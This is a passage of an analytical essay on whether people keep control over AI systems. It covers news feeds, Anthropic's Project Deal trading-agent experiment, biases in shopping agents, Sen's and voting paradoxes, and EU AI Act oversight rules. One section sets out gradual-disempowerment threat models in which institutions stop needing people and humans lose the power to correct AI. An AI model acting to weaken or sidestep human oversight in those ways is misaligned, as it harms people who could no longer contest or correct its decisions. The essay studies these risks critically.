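*Out of control?* describes an experiment in which 248 people used a news recommender, and those who could adjust its settings felt more in control. This could be because they were offered control, because their choices changed the news they saw, or both. *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (2026) isolates the effect of the offer by having people rate identical posts, so any difference in their ratings can't come from the posts.

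A feed's interface can also affect how much control people feel they have. In *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026), 20 people used their own TikTok accounts in four versions of the app. When videos played only after a tap, the average score for sense of agency rose from 4.56 to 5.25. When the feed paused after a fixed number of videos, the score rose only to 4.75, which could be due to chance. The same algorithm chose the videos in every version. Tapping gave people some direct control over whether each video played, but none over what TikTok offered them next.

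Even so, many of them preferred the pauses to the tapping. One explained that he opened TikTok to let himself "be carried along". Someone who knowingly chooses that hasn't lost control in any worrying sense, and Sunstein would say the same of a person who chooses not to choose. People who give a low score for felt control therefore aren't always complaining.

### How much would she notice?

Suppose the tenant's feed shows her 50 stories a day, of which 10 on average are about crime. She asks for less crime, and the average falls to 8. By chance alone, the daily number would typically vary by about

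$$\sqrt{50 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 2.8$$

so she couldn't tell from one day whether the request had worked. If she counted for a week before and a week after, she would expect totals of 70 and 56. A drop that large would happen by chance roughly one time in ten even if the system had ignored her, and the news itself changes from week to week. On Threads, her request would have expired by then.

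She would easily notice an effect as large as the one in the TikTok test, where cooking videos fell from 61 in 200 to about 10. Felt control is therefore reasonable evidence when effects are large and quick, but poor evidence when they are small or slow. In the Letterboxd study, people rated control a full point higher with the request box. The study had no fake box for comparison, so part of that gain may come from expectations. But the gain was much larger than the placebo effect Hsu and colleagues found, and the share of films people had already seen fell from 15% to 5%, which expectations could not produce.

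Satisfaction is even weaker evidence. A person may like her feed because the platform guessed well, because the news was cheerful or because she enjoyed using a slider. Her survey answers can't show whether her request changed the feed, since she never sees the feed she would have had without it. Participants in Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents traded for people, likewise failed to notice when they had lost out.

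People's habit of blaming themselves makes this more serious. Pettit's virtual control depends on people noticing that something is wrong and objecting. If the tenant concludes that she phrased her request badly, she will rephrase it instead of complaining, and the vendor will have no reason to look for a fault.

Showing users how their requests change the feed would help. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) found in interviews that people felt more in control when they could see what their actions had changed. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a log of everything a user has asked for. She could edit the log later, and "up" and "down" buttons would give her some control over how much weight each request gets.

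A platform that handles requests as CTRL-Rec does could go further by calculating the same ranking with the weight on the tenant's request set to zero. It could then tell her that ten of today's stories would have been about crime without her request, and that eight are with it. She might decide that two fewer is not enough. She would still have to trust the company's count, unless outside researchers could check it with copied accounts, as they did on TikTok.

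## What happens when AI agents trade on stated preferences?

Researchers could check TikTok's controls by copying an account and changing one thing about it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a similar test of a whole market. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 employees an AI agent each and had the agents trade the employees' belongings. It ran the market four times from the same instructions, so it could see what changed when people's stated preferences stayed the same.

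The employees had about as much say as the tenant. Each talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into standing instructions. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language on the company's Slack, and could not consult anyone. Each person started with $100, and people brought in the real goods to swap afterwards. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should operate this way outside an experiment.

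### Four markets, one set of instructions

In two of the four runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, and nobody knew which until after people had judged their results from all four in a survey.

The agents made 186 deals in the real run, worth just over $4,000 in total. People were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. So a short conversation about preferences was enough for the agents to run a working market in used goods.

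In the mixed runs, a seller with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and a buyer with the stronger model paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. People with the stronger model also completed about two more deals. One employee's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, so the price gaps may be too large if stronger agents also found better opportunities.

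People rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a third of the time, so these rankings don't show whether people slightly preferred the better model or had no preference.

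Ranking the Haiku run higher wasn't necessarily a mistake, either. People were comparing everything they bought and sold in each run, and someone might happily lose $3 on a lamp if she also got the books she wanted. The fairness ratings are more worrying because they concern individual deals. These people could also see how they had done in the other runs, while an ordinary customer would have only one result to judge by.

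The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, were spending money they had been given, and mostly wished one another well. The company was also studying its own product. In a market where firms try to exploit one another's agents, the gaps could be much larger, or people might watch their agents more closely.

### Which instructions made a difference?

The agents followed some requests closely. An employee called Rowan asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent tipped its hat and wiped away tears through every negotiation. Requests to bargain hard had much less visible effect on the results.

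| What people told their agents | What happened |
|---|---|
| To use a particular style | The agents adopted it |
| A higher asking price | Items that sold went for more |
| To bargain hard when selling | A 5-point higher chance of selling and about $1 more per item, once asking prices are taken into account; both could be chance |
| To bargain hard when buying | They paid $0.56 more, which could be chance |

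Sellers who asked their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which explains nearly all of the difference.

Anthropic concludes that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions, but its data don't quite establish this. The estimate for tough buyers has a margin of error of roughly $4 either way, so bargaining hard might have saved them $3, more than the stronger model saved. People were also randomly assigned a model but chose their own instructions, so those who wanted a tough agent may have differed in other ways.

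Other experiments suggest that instructions can strongly affect outcomes, but that people are bad at guessing which ones matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between agents over supply contracts. Swapping which side had the more capable model shifted the division of the gains by about 17 percentage points, but the level of patience specified in an agent's instructions had the largest effect. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with over 180,000 negotiations between agents that participants had instructed. Warm agents did better, although many participants had expected a ruthless one to win, according to MIT Sloan.

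Numbers seem to work more reliably than adjectives. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that a camera with a higher opening price generally sold for more, and *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a market influenced even agents on the opposite side. So a tenant who wants a good price for her old sofa should probably name a high one, tell her agent there is no hurry, and ask it to be nice. Telling it to "bargain hard" may have no effect.

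*Agentic Interactions*, by the economists Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, is harder to reconcile with Project Deal. It found that results varied systematically with who had written an agent's instructions, and that people differ in "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue what they actually want. The findings may differ because Claude interviewed everyone in Project Deal, which may have evened out differences in how well people express themselves. If so, a good interviewer would help people who are bad at writing instructions, but nobody has tested this.

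### The second snowboard

One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it a little uncanny that Claude had modeled his preferences so accurately from so little information.

The purchase matched his taste almost perfectly, since he had once picked the same board himself. But owning a snowboard removes most of the reason to buy another. In the terms used earlier, the agent matched his preference but failed to track his reasons, because it would have bought the board whether or not he already had one. A more accurate model of his taste would only have made the same purchase more likely.

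He could have prevented it with one sentence if the interview had prompted him to say it or the agent had been able to check before buying. Whoever writes the questions therefore has some influence over the result. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines that influence in simulated shopping. A shop's agent has a commercial reason to ask a customer what she likes, but little reason to ask what is already in her cupboard.

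Another employee, Mikaela, told her agent it could spend up to $5 on a present for itself, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. This didn't go against her preferences, because she had deliberately left the choice open, whereas the man with two snowboards had left something open without realising it.

### What agents buy when people leave something open

People who tell an agent to buy something nearly always leave some details unspecified. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured what influences the agent's choice in such cases. They built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, then randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. Three models shopped for a person who had given no particular requirements.

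All three preferred the top row. In the statistical model fitted to Claude Sonnet 4's choices, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, and the price subtracts 1.623 times its logarithm. A product that moves up from the bottom row can therefore multiply its price by

$$e^{1.224/1.623} \approx 2.1$$

and still be as likely to sell. The factor is about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 but only 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" badge had a large effect too. It raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini.

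These models made almost no mistakes when a customer specified a budget, a colour or a brand. But telling them to ignore a product's position on the page barely reduced its effect. Also telling them to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price, but products at the top of the page kept some advantage. Gemini favoured the bottom row before an update and the top row after it, so a customer who repeated her request might have received a different product for no reason she could see.

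Fixing one such bias doesn't fix the others. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. A customer might want certain dishes and somewhere to park, and her agent succeeded only if it got everything on her list. The order of search results made little difference to the leading models, but agents took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Taking the first offer does the customer no harm if the others are equal, but an agent that stops there can't know whether they are.

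When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers.

The models in both studies are now old, and some of these faults look fixable. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent that pursued whichever buyer made a slightly higher opening offer and never discovered that another could pay much more. After training, the agent tested all the buyers before settling on one.

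However, greater capability doesn't give agents the same preferences. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels without any information about the traveller. Five small models chose the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time, whatever it was like. Most of the others weighed price and quality, and the more capable ones did so more consistently, but they differed widely in how much weight they gave each. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night, while the much smaller Phi-4 Mini chose rooms averaging $393.

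Models from one company differed too. At a typical price of $250, the largest GPT-5.4 model would pay $107 more for one extra point in guest reviews, and the smallest would pay $500 more. A booking service that moved its customers to the smaller model to save money would also change how much those customers spent on hotels. Kireyev found that the dollar amounts shifted with the format of the question, but the order of the models mostly stayed the same.

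Sellers can make use of such tastes. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) attached sales lines such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the agents chose it only half the time. Six variations that had each drawn at least 95% of choices at equal prices were worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the price. The strongest could cost a customer about $21 on a $100 pair of headphones without her agent breaking any of her instructions.

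Her words still matter. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice* (2026) changed the customer's request while keeping the products fixed, much as the earlier test changed the tenant's statement. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the reference product 44.7% of the time with the real request and 13.3% of the time with somebody else's. With no request, it always replied that it had too little information to choose. The test was fairly easy, since the swapped request often concerned a different kind of product. Still, an agent that declines to guess avoids much of the problem.

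### Obedient agents and unseen causes

An agent can follow a person's stated preferences while something else determines which of the acceptable outcomes she gets, as with the flat's warm and frugal plans. In these markets, that may be the model she was given or the order in which offers arrived. If the seller of the folding bike would have accepted anything above $30, then $38 and $65 both fit her stated preferences, and the model behind her agent determined which price she got.

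No seller controls a market price, because buyers have preferences too. A defender of delegation can rightly say that a seller doesn't lack control over her bike just because other people won't pay what she wants. But this doesn't explain the $27 gap, since the buyer was the same person with the same instructions, and neither the buyer nor the seller had changed what they wanted.

A better reply for the defender is that she controlled the things she mentioned. She sold the bike to someone who wanted it, at a price she could accept. If she was mainly trying to clear space, the $27 may matter to her no more than the brand of her oats. But she can't easily judge whether the $27 matters without knowing what other price she might have got.

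Project Deal assigned the models at random, so nobody gained power over a seller. Elsewhere, companies decide which customers get which model, and shops decide what goes in the top row, so Pettit's worry about depending on someone's favour applies.

If people said more about their preferences, fewer outcomes would fit, but they can also reveal how much they are willing to pay. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an agent shopped for headphones on behalf of customers such as a consultant who takes long flights and wants something reliable. Another model read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the most that the customer would pay. Across customers whose limits ran from $50 to $500, the estimates rose by about a dollar for every extra dollar of the limit, although nobody had told the agent any figure. When the agent had only a secret budget and no description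 of the customer, the estimates rose by 21 cents per extra dollar.

Removing personal details from the conversation hardly helped, because the way the agent shopped still revealed information about the customer. The agent had done nothing wrong, and it revealed more when it represented her better. Alavi and Nozari measured what a seller could work out, not whether any seller charged more. Still, the tenant might reasonably hesitate to tell her agent how much she hates being cold.

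### Don't human agents raise the same problem?

People have always delegated to others whose work they can't see. Someone who sells a house through an estate agent doesn't know what price a better agent would have got, or whether her own agent gave up too early. Allouah and colleagues point out that human shoppers also favour products near the top of a page and products with badges. If people can hire a broker and still have control, then hidden influences on the result aren't enough to show that they lose control by using an AI agent.

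I think this reply defeats any argument that treats unseen causes as fatal by themselves.

Delegating to an AI can also leave people better off. In the *Choose Your Agent* (2026) experiment, 243 people bargained in groups of three, using different kinds of AI help. About 44% preferred an adviser whose suggestions they could accept or reject, and only 19% preferred a delegate that acted for them, yet the groups' joint gains rose significantly only with delegates.

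Unlike most house sellers, the employees in Project Deal didn't see offers before their agents accepted them. They were more like someone who gives a broker full authority to sell without checking back. This difference could disappear, because AI agents can be designed to check back before accepting an offer.

The problem of scale is harder to design away. A model's biases affect everyone who uses it, while a human broker's affect only her own clients, and another broker may have the opposite biases. When Gemini's preferred row changed, it was as if every broker in a large firm had changed her habits on the same day.

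A human agent also brings a lot of shared understanding that nobody has to state. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people seemed to trade by unwritten rules of fairness. Those rules matter if, like one participant in Project Deal, you don't want your colleagues to think of you as a haggler. Models can have quite unusual tastes. Kireyev's models would pay between $68 and $1,071 a night for an extra review point, compared with about $61 or less in the studies of human travellers he collected. The size of the gap is uncertain because those studies measured somewhat different things and he didn't have people do the same tasks.

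In other respects, an AI agent is better than a human broker. A broker on commission may prefer a quick sale to a good one. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes and not to conflicting interests, though an agent provided by a shop could easily have both. It is also inexpensive to repeat a sale with an AI agent to see what difference the agent made, which nobody can do with a broker selling a house. Users could therefore know far more about their agent than a broker's clients ever know about their broker, but only if someone ran the tests and told them the results. The owner of the folding bike could find out about the other price only because Anthropic had sold the bike more than once.

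## Who is in control when many people share an environment?

Each agent in Project Deal worked for one person, but a building's system works for everyone who lives there, and they want different things. The tenant has asked for "comfortable, cheap, healthy", while her neighbour may want a hot stairwell and a crate of beer. Platforms and cities have the same problem on a larger scale. Something has to combine these preferences, and sometimes every way of combining them leaves at least one person without even a small area of control.

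### Two residents and a box of crisps

Sen's theorem about unanimous wishes and personal spheres needs only two people and three options. Suppose a grocer sends the building a free box of crisps. The system can give it to the tenant ($T$), give it to her neighbour Omar ($O$), or send it back ($S$).

The tenant wants to eat healthily, so she would like the box of crisps to go back. But she worries about Omar's heart and would rather eat the crisps herself than let him have them. Omar loves crisps, but he would most like the tenant to eat them, because he thinks she never enjoys herself. He hates waste, so he ranks sending them back last.

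| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Send it back | Tenant gets it | Omar gets it |
| Omar | Tenant gets it | Omar gets it | Send it back |

The building has two rules. Each resident decides what he or she eats, and the system never picks an outcome if everyone prefers another one that is available (economists call this the Pareto principle). Both sound harmless, but together they rule out every option:

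1. $S$ and $T$ differ only in what the tenant eats, so her preference settles the matter and $S$ beats $T$.
2. $O$ and $S$ differ only in what Omar eats, so his preference settles it and $O$ beats $S$.
3. Both of them prefer $T$ to $O$, so $T$ beats $O$.

Writing $\succ$ for "beats", we get a cycle:

$$S \succ T \succ O \succ S$$

Better information wouldn't help, because the system already has complete information about what both people want. Sen's own example involved a prude, a libertine and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

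Nozick's solution is to let people exercise their rights first and then make the collective choice among the options that remain. The tenant refuses the crisps, Omar accepts them, and each has controlled their own diet. Both would have preferred the tenant to eat them, but most people would probably accept that loss.

Allan Gibbard suggested that people could instead trade their rights away. Omar and the tenant would both prefer that she eat the crisps than that he have them, so he could promise not to take the box if she eats them. But she would have a reason to send the box back as soon as he wasn't looking, and enforcing the deal would mean watching what she eats.

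### Why robust control makes this harder

The problem might also never come up. Two people can rank three outcomes in 36 ways, and only two of those produce a cycle here. Neighbours who care only about their own diets will never have either of those pairs of rankings.

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Republican?* (2004), List argued that Pettit can't rely on this hope. If the tenant controls her diet only because Omar happens not to mind what she eats, her control depends on his favour, which Pettit rules out. So a republican needs a rule that works for all 36 combinations, including the two for which Sen proved no rule works.

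A republican can reply by giving up the Pareto principle within personal spheres. This seems reasonable, since the principle is why the residents' opinions about each other's food count at all. The system would then sometimes deliver a result that everyone likes less than another, but the residents could still make a deal themselves.

That reply works for crisps, because each resident's diet can be decided separately. It doesn't work if one thermostat controls the heating in both flats and she wants 19 degrees while he wants 24. If one resident's preference is decisive, the other's can't be, so they can both have control over the heating only in a weaker sense.

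### Three residents and a vote

Voting is the obvious way to share control. At the end of the year the building has £3,000 left over, and the system offers to spend it on a warmer stairwell, a rent rebate or a roof garden. Three residents (the tenant, Omar and Priya) state their preferences.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Stairwell | Rebate | Garden |
| Omar | Rebate | Garden | Stairwell |
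| Priya | Garden | Stairwell | Rebate |

The stairwell beats the rebate by two votes to one, the rebate beats the garden, and the garden beats the stairwell, so no option wins every comparison. If the system compares two options first and then compares the winner with the third, the third option wins, which means the result depends on the order of the comparisons.

| First comparison | Winner | Then against | Final result |
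|---|---|---|---|
| Stairwell or rebate | Stairwell | Garden | Garden |
| Rebate or garden | Rebate | Stairwell | Stairwell |
| Garden or stairwell | Garden | Rebate | Rebate |

Whichever option is introduced last wins. Someone who wants a roof garden only has to save it for the second round, and can then truthfully tell the residents that the system counted every preference. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help, because all three options get three points and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule.

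Residents who know the order could vote tactically. In the first row, the tenant could vote for the rebate in the first round to stop the garden, which she likes least. But if everyone votes tactically, each order still leads to a different result, so whoever sets the order can get any of the three results. People who only state a ranking once can't adjust their votes between rounds.

If every ranking is equally likely, three people choosing among three options produce a cycle one time in 18, and neighbours with similar tastes may do so less often. But in 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that cycles are normal when options vary along two or more dimensions, such as temperature and cost. If everyone votes for what they actually prefer, someone who controls the order of the votes can then reach almost any result, given enough rounds.

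### Influence on the result, control over the rules

With the first order in the table, any one of the three residents could have prevented the roof garden by stating a different ranking. Each would therefore pass the earlier test of whether changing a person's statement changes the outcome. But none of them chose the three options, the order of the votes or the rule that two votes beat one.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people have control at this level only if they can, in practice, shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions, and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. A resident could have a good deal of influence over how the £3,000 is spent and still be unable to do any of these things.

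The difference can arise without voting cycles. A city might ask everyone how they want to travel and then set its traffic lights to minimise the average delay per vehicle. A bus with sixty passengers would count as much as a car with one, and pedestrians wouldn't count at all. Even if more people asked for shorter waits at crossings, it wouldn't help much until somebody changed what the system minimises.

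Like the users who didn't want to write system prompts, most residents don't want to design a voting procedure. It matters more whether they could do anything about it if a manager designed one badly.

### The kind manager

Suppose the building's manager is excellent. She varies the order of the votes so that nobody always loses, reads every complaint, and has never put her own taste in gardens first. But she answers to nobody, and the residents can't remove her or change the rules without her agreement. Like the oil-rich ruler, she *dominates* them in Pettit's sense, because they don't control her power to interfere in their choices.

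Pettit's example, which Qizilbash discusses, is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, lets her do almost anything she likes within the conventions of the time. He forbids macaroons, but she hides them in her skirts. Pettit says that Nora has "free rein" but is unfree because Torvald can pull in the reins whenever he wants. At the end of the play, Nora tells Torvald that she came to share his tastes, "or I pretended to".

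If the manager's residents say they are happy, they too may have adopted her tastes, or be hiding macaroons of their own.

Sen objects that, on Pettit's view, the disabled woman with kind volunteers is unfree, just like one whom nobody helps. On that view, we also can't say that residents have more freedom under a kind manager than in a building where nobody repairs the boiler. Sen is surely right that this difference matters. He treats freedom as having several aspects, and the absence of domination needn't be the only one. The residents can be grateful to the manager and still want a way to dismiss her.

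In his work on democracy, Pettit asks for everyone to have an equal share in controlling the government, rather than a veto, which would be impossible where people disagree. Under his "tough luck test", people who lose a decision should be able to put it down to bad luck and not to somebody's power over them. If the residents draw lots for the order of the votes and the garden wins, the tenant can think of her cold stairwell as bad luck. She can't if the manager, who loves gardening, chose the order, even for a good reason.

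AI companies are setting up something like the manager's position for themselves. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a body to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. They say it is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers on the industry's behalf. But a government agency oversees FINRA, and the new body has no equivalent overseer. It might do excellent work, but people outside the companies would still depend on it choosing to do so.

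### When institutions stop needing people

Residents without formal power may still have some influence over a landlord because he needs their rent. But if the building's batteries earn more by trading electricity than the flats earn in rent, he can still listen to complaints but loses very little by ignoring them. An empty flat might even leave him more electricity to sell.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) fear that something similar could happen to whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that institutions have served people partly because those institutions depended on them. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI rather than from its citizens' work has less reason to represent those citizens. AI could also give states more influence over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's losses of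 influence over the economy, culture and politics to reinforce one another. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, and they don't think that making each system do what its designers intend would be enough to prevent it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes another way people could lose control. Human deliberation looks slow, so institutions delegate more to AI. People then get worse at deliberating, until they can no longer contest what the AI does. They keep their votes and formal authority but lose the power that used to come with them. Any of these steps might not happen, for example if people used AI to deliberate better.

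*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes several objections:

- *People will still own things.* If AI systems earn no wages, the income they produce goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily.
- *Some people will stay in charge.* It is hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were truthful and served them well. The likelier result is that a few people have far too much power.
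- *Handing over decisions may be good.* People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI could give them more effective control of their situation.
- *There will be time to respond.* A gradual process gives people a chance to see what is going wrong, and AI could help them fix it.

The first objection is weaker than it looks because, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself acknowledges, only a small fraction of people own much capital. Everyone else would depend on tax-funded support from a state that no longer needs them.

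The second is a strong objection to the claim that *all* humans would lose power. One possible answer is that people at the top often serve their institutions more than they direct them. The British king, for example, has no say in tax rates, though taxes are collected in his name. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so the example is weak evidence for a quiet, gradual loss. Even if the landlord is still in charge, that is little comfort to the tenant.

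The success of the third objection depends on whether people can take back control of decisions. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A city that lets an AI run its traffic lights for a decade, but could replace it after an election, hasn't been permanently disempowered. However, an election isn't enough to restore control if nobody at city hall still knows how to run the lights.

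Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises an objection similar to the fourth. He complains that scenarios of gradual disempowerment show societies moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, although people have often organised against technologies they disliked. American polls cited by Austin give Jedlička some support. In them, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down.

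However, opposition doesn't automatically give people a say. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed safety standards that CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes as voluntary. Austin objects that a few officials and executives are making such decisions in private meetings, without a public vote.

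### Asking the public for the rules

Some companies have asked the public what rules their systems should follow. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company tried this for the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

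OpenAI's researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. So the public changed some of the rules, but OpenAI had chosen the prompts, which it admits shaped the answers, and it didn't check the final proposals with the participants. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority, which users and other companies can't override.

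One of the deferred changes shows how little control the participants had over the result. They had generally favoured letting the models write erotica for consenting adults. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon do so for verified adults, to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). By March 2026 the company had dropped the plan. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), one legal scholar calls this "simply a pure business decision", while another analyst points to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health.

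OpenAI may have been right to drop it. The participants had judged each answer separately, without weighing erotica against the safety of children, and the later pressure also came from the public. But the participants couldn't insist on their answer or ask for another round when the company changed its mind. OpenAI describes such exercises as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but in this one people influenced only some rules, and OpenAI decided which.

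*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly representing the world's population and independent of AI companies and national governments. If the assembly chose its own questions, no company could steer it by choosing them. It would still need some way to make companies follow its answers. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) considers people's leverage over alignment to be greatest in the documents that encode models' values, but warns that American laws regulating the contents of those documents would raise First Amendment problems. Without such a law, the assembly could bind an American company only as long as the company agreed to be bound.

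## What does the law require of settings, oversight and prompts?

OpenAI could set aside its participants' views on erotica because no law obliged it to follow them. The law does give people's stated wishes force in some areas, but how much varies widely. If the tenant's flat were in Amsterdam, EU law would entitle her to a Facebook feed that stays the way she set it, but to nothing comparable for the heating and groceries that her system chooses from three words, "comfortable, cheap, healthy". If she typed a description into an image generator, the US Copyright Office would hold that she hadn't controlled the resulting picture enough to be its author.

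### Trained people with a stop button

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provision, copied online in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what those people must be able to do. The table applies that list to the tenant's building as if its system were high-risk.

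| The overseer must be able to | In the tenant's building |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions | Know that it judges nutrition badly, and notice when meals get saltier |
| Stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems | Remember that a tidy weekly report can be wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Tell a forecast of the heating bill from a promise |
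| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Cancel a grocery order |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Shut down the heating controller without letting the pipes freeze |

An overseer with these abilities would meet much of the tracing condition, because she would understand the system and know that supervising it was her job. The list also overlaps with what Roff and Moyes proposed for weapons, but it doesn't include tracking. A system could ignore everyone's reasons until somebody overrode it and still comply, because the purpose of Article 14 is to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not to make systems follow people's wishes.

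The Act also gives these abilities to the overseer, not to the person the system affects. The deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system professionally, appoints the overseers. In the building, that would be the landlord, who could satisfy this article by training an employee and giving her the stop button, even if the tenant had none. Another article lets people ask for an explanation of some high-risk decisions that seriously affect them, but only after the decision has been made.

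It is odd for the law to require awareness of over-reliance, because an employee who supervises forty flats and has one minute for each may know that she trusts the system too much and still approve everything. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems, and so doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of over-reliance.

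Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties in July 2026, days before they were due to start. According to the National Law Review, standalone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write down how companies can comply. That is a fair reason, because it is hard to build an adequate stop button before anyone has specified what counts as adequate. But people already subject to the standalone systems will go sixteen more months without the protection.

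### Why feeds and shopping agents fall outside

Even in 2028, Article 14 won't cover most environments in which people only state preferences, because it applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III or if it is part of certain products that already need safety checks. Feeds and shopping agents normally meet neither condition. Reviglio and Fabbri's *Navigating the Digital Services Act* recounts that the European Parliament voted to add social media recommenders to the list, but the final version left them out. Annex III does include safety components in the supply of heating. That might cover software that keeps a district heating network from failing, but is unlikely to cover a system that chooses between 18 and 19 degrees for a bedroom.

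Reviglio and Fabbri see an inconsistency here, because another EU law treats the same recommenders as possible risks to elections, fundamental rights and mental health. The two laws can probably be reconciled. A trained overseer who can reverse an output makes sense for a rejected loan, which is one decision about one person. Nobody could usefully review every ranking a large feed produces, and any harm comes mostly from the rule behind the rankings. But this explains only why feeds need a different kind of oversight from loans.

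Parts of the AI Act apply to feeds and shopping agents anyway. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The harm requirement excludes many cases. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who picked a sponsored book, but a regulator would struggle to show that choosing an unwanted e-book is a significant harm.

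### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes that necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

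Because the right covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a bank could try to avoid it by paying a clerk to click "confirm". European data protection authorities therefore say that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores but left lending decisions to others. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The opioid scores that Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe raise a similar problem, because officially the doctor decides.

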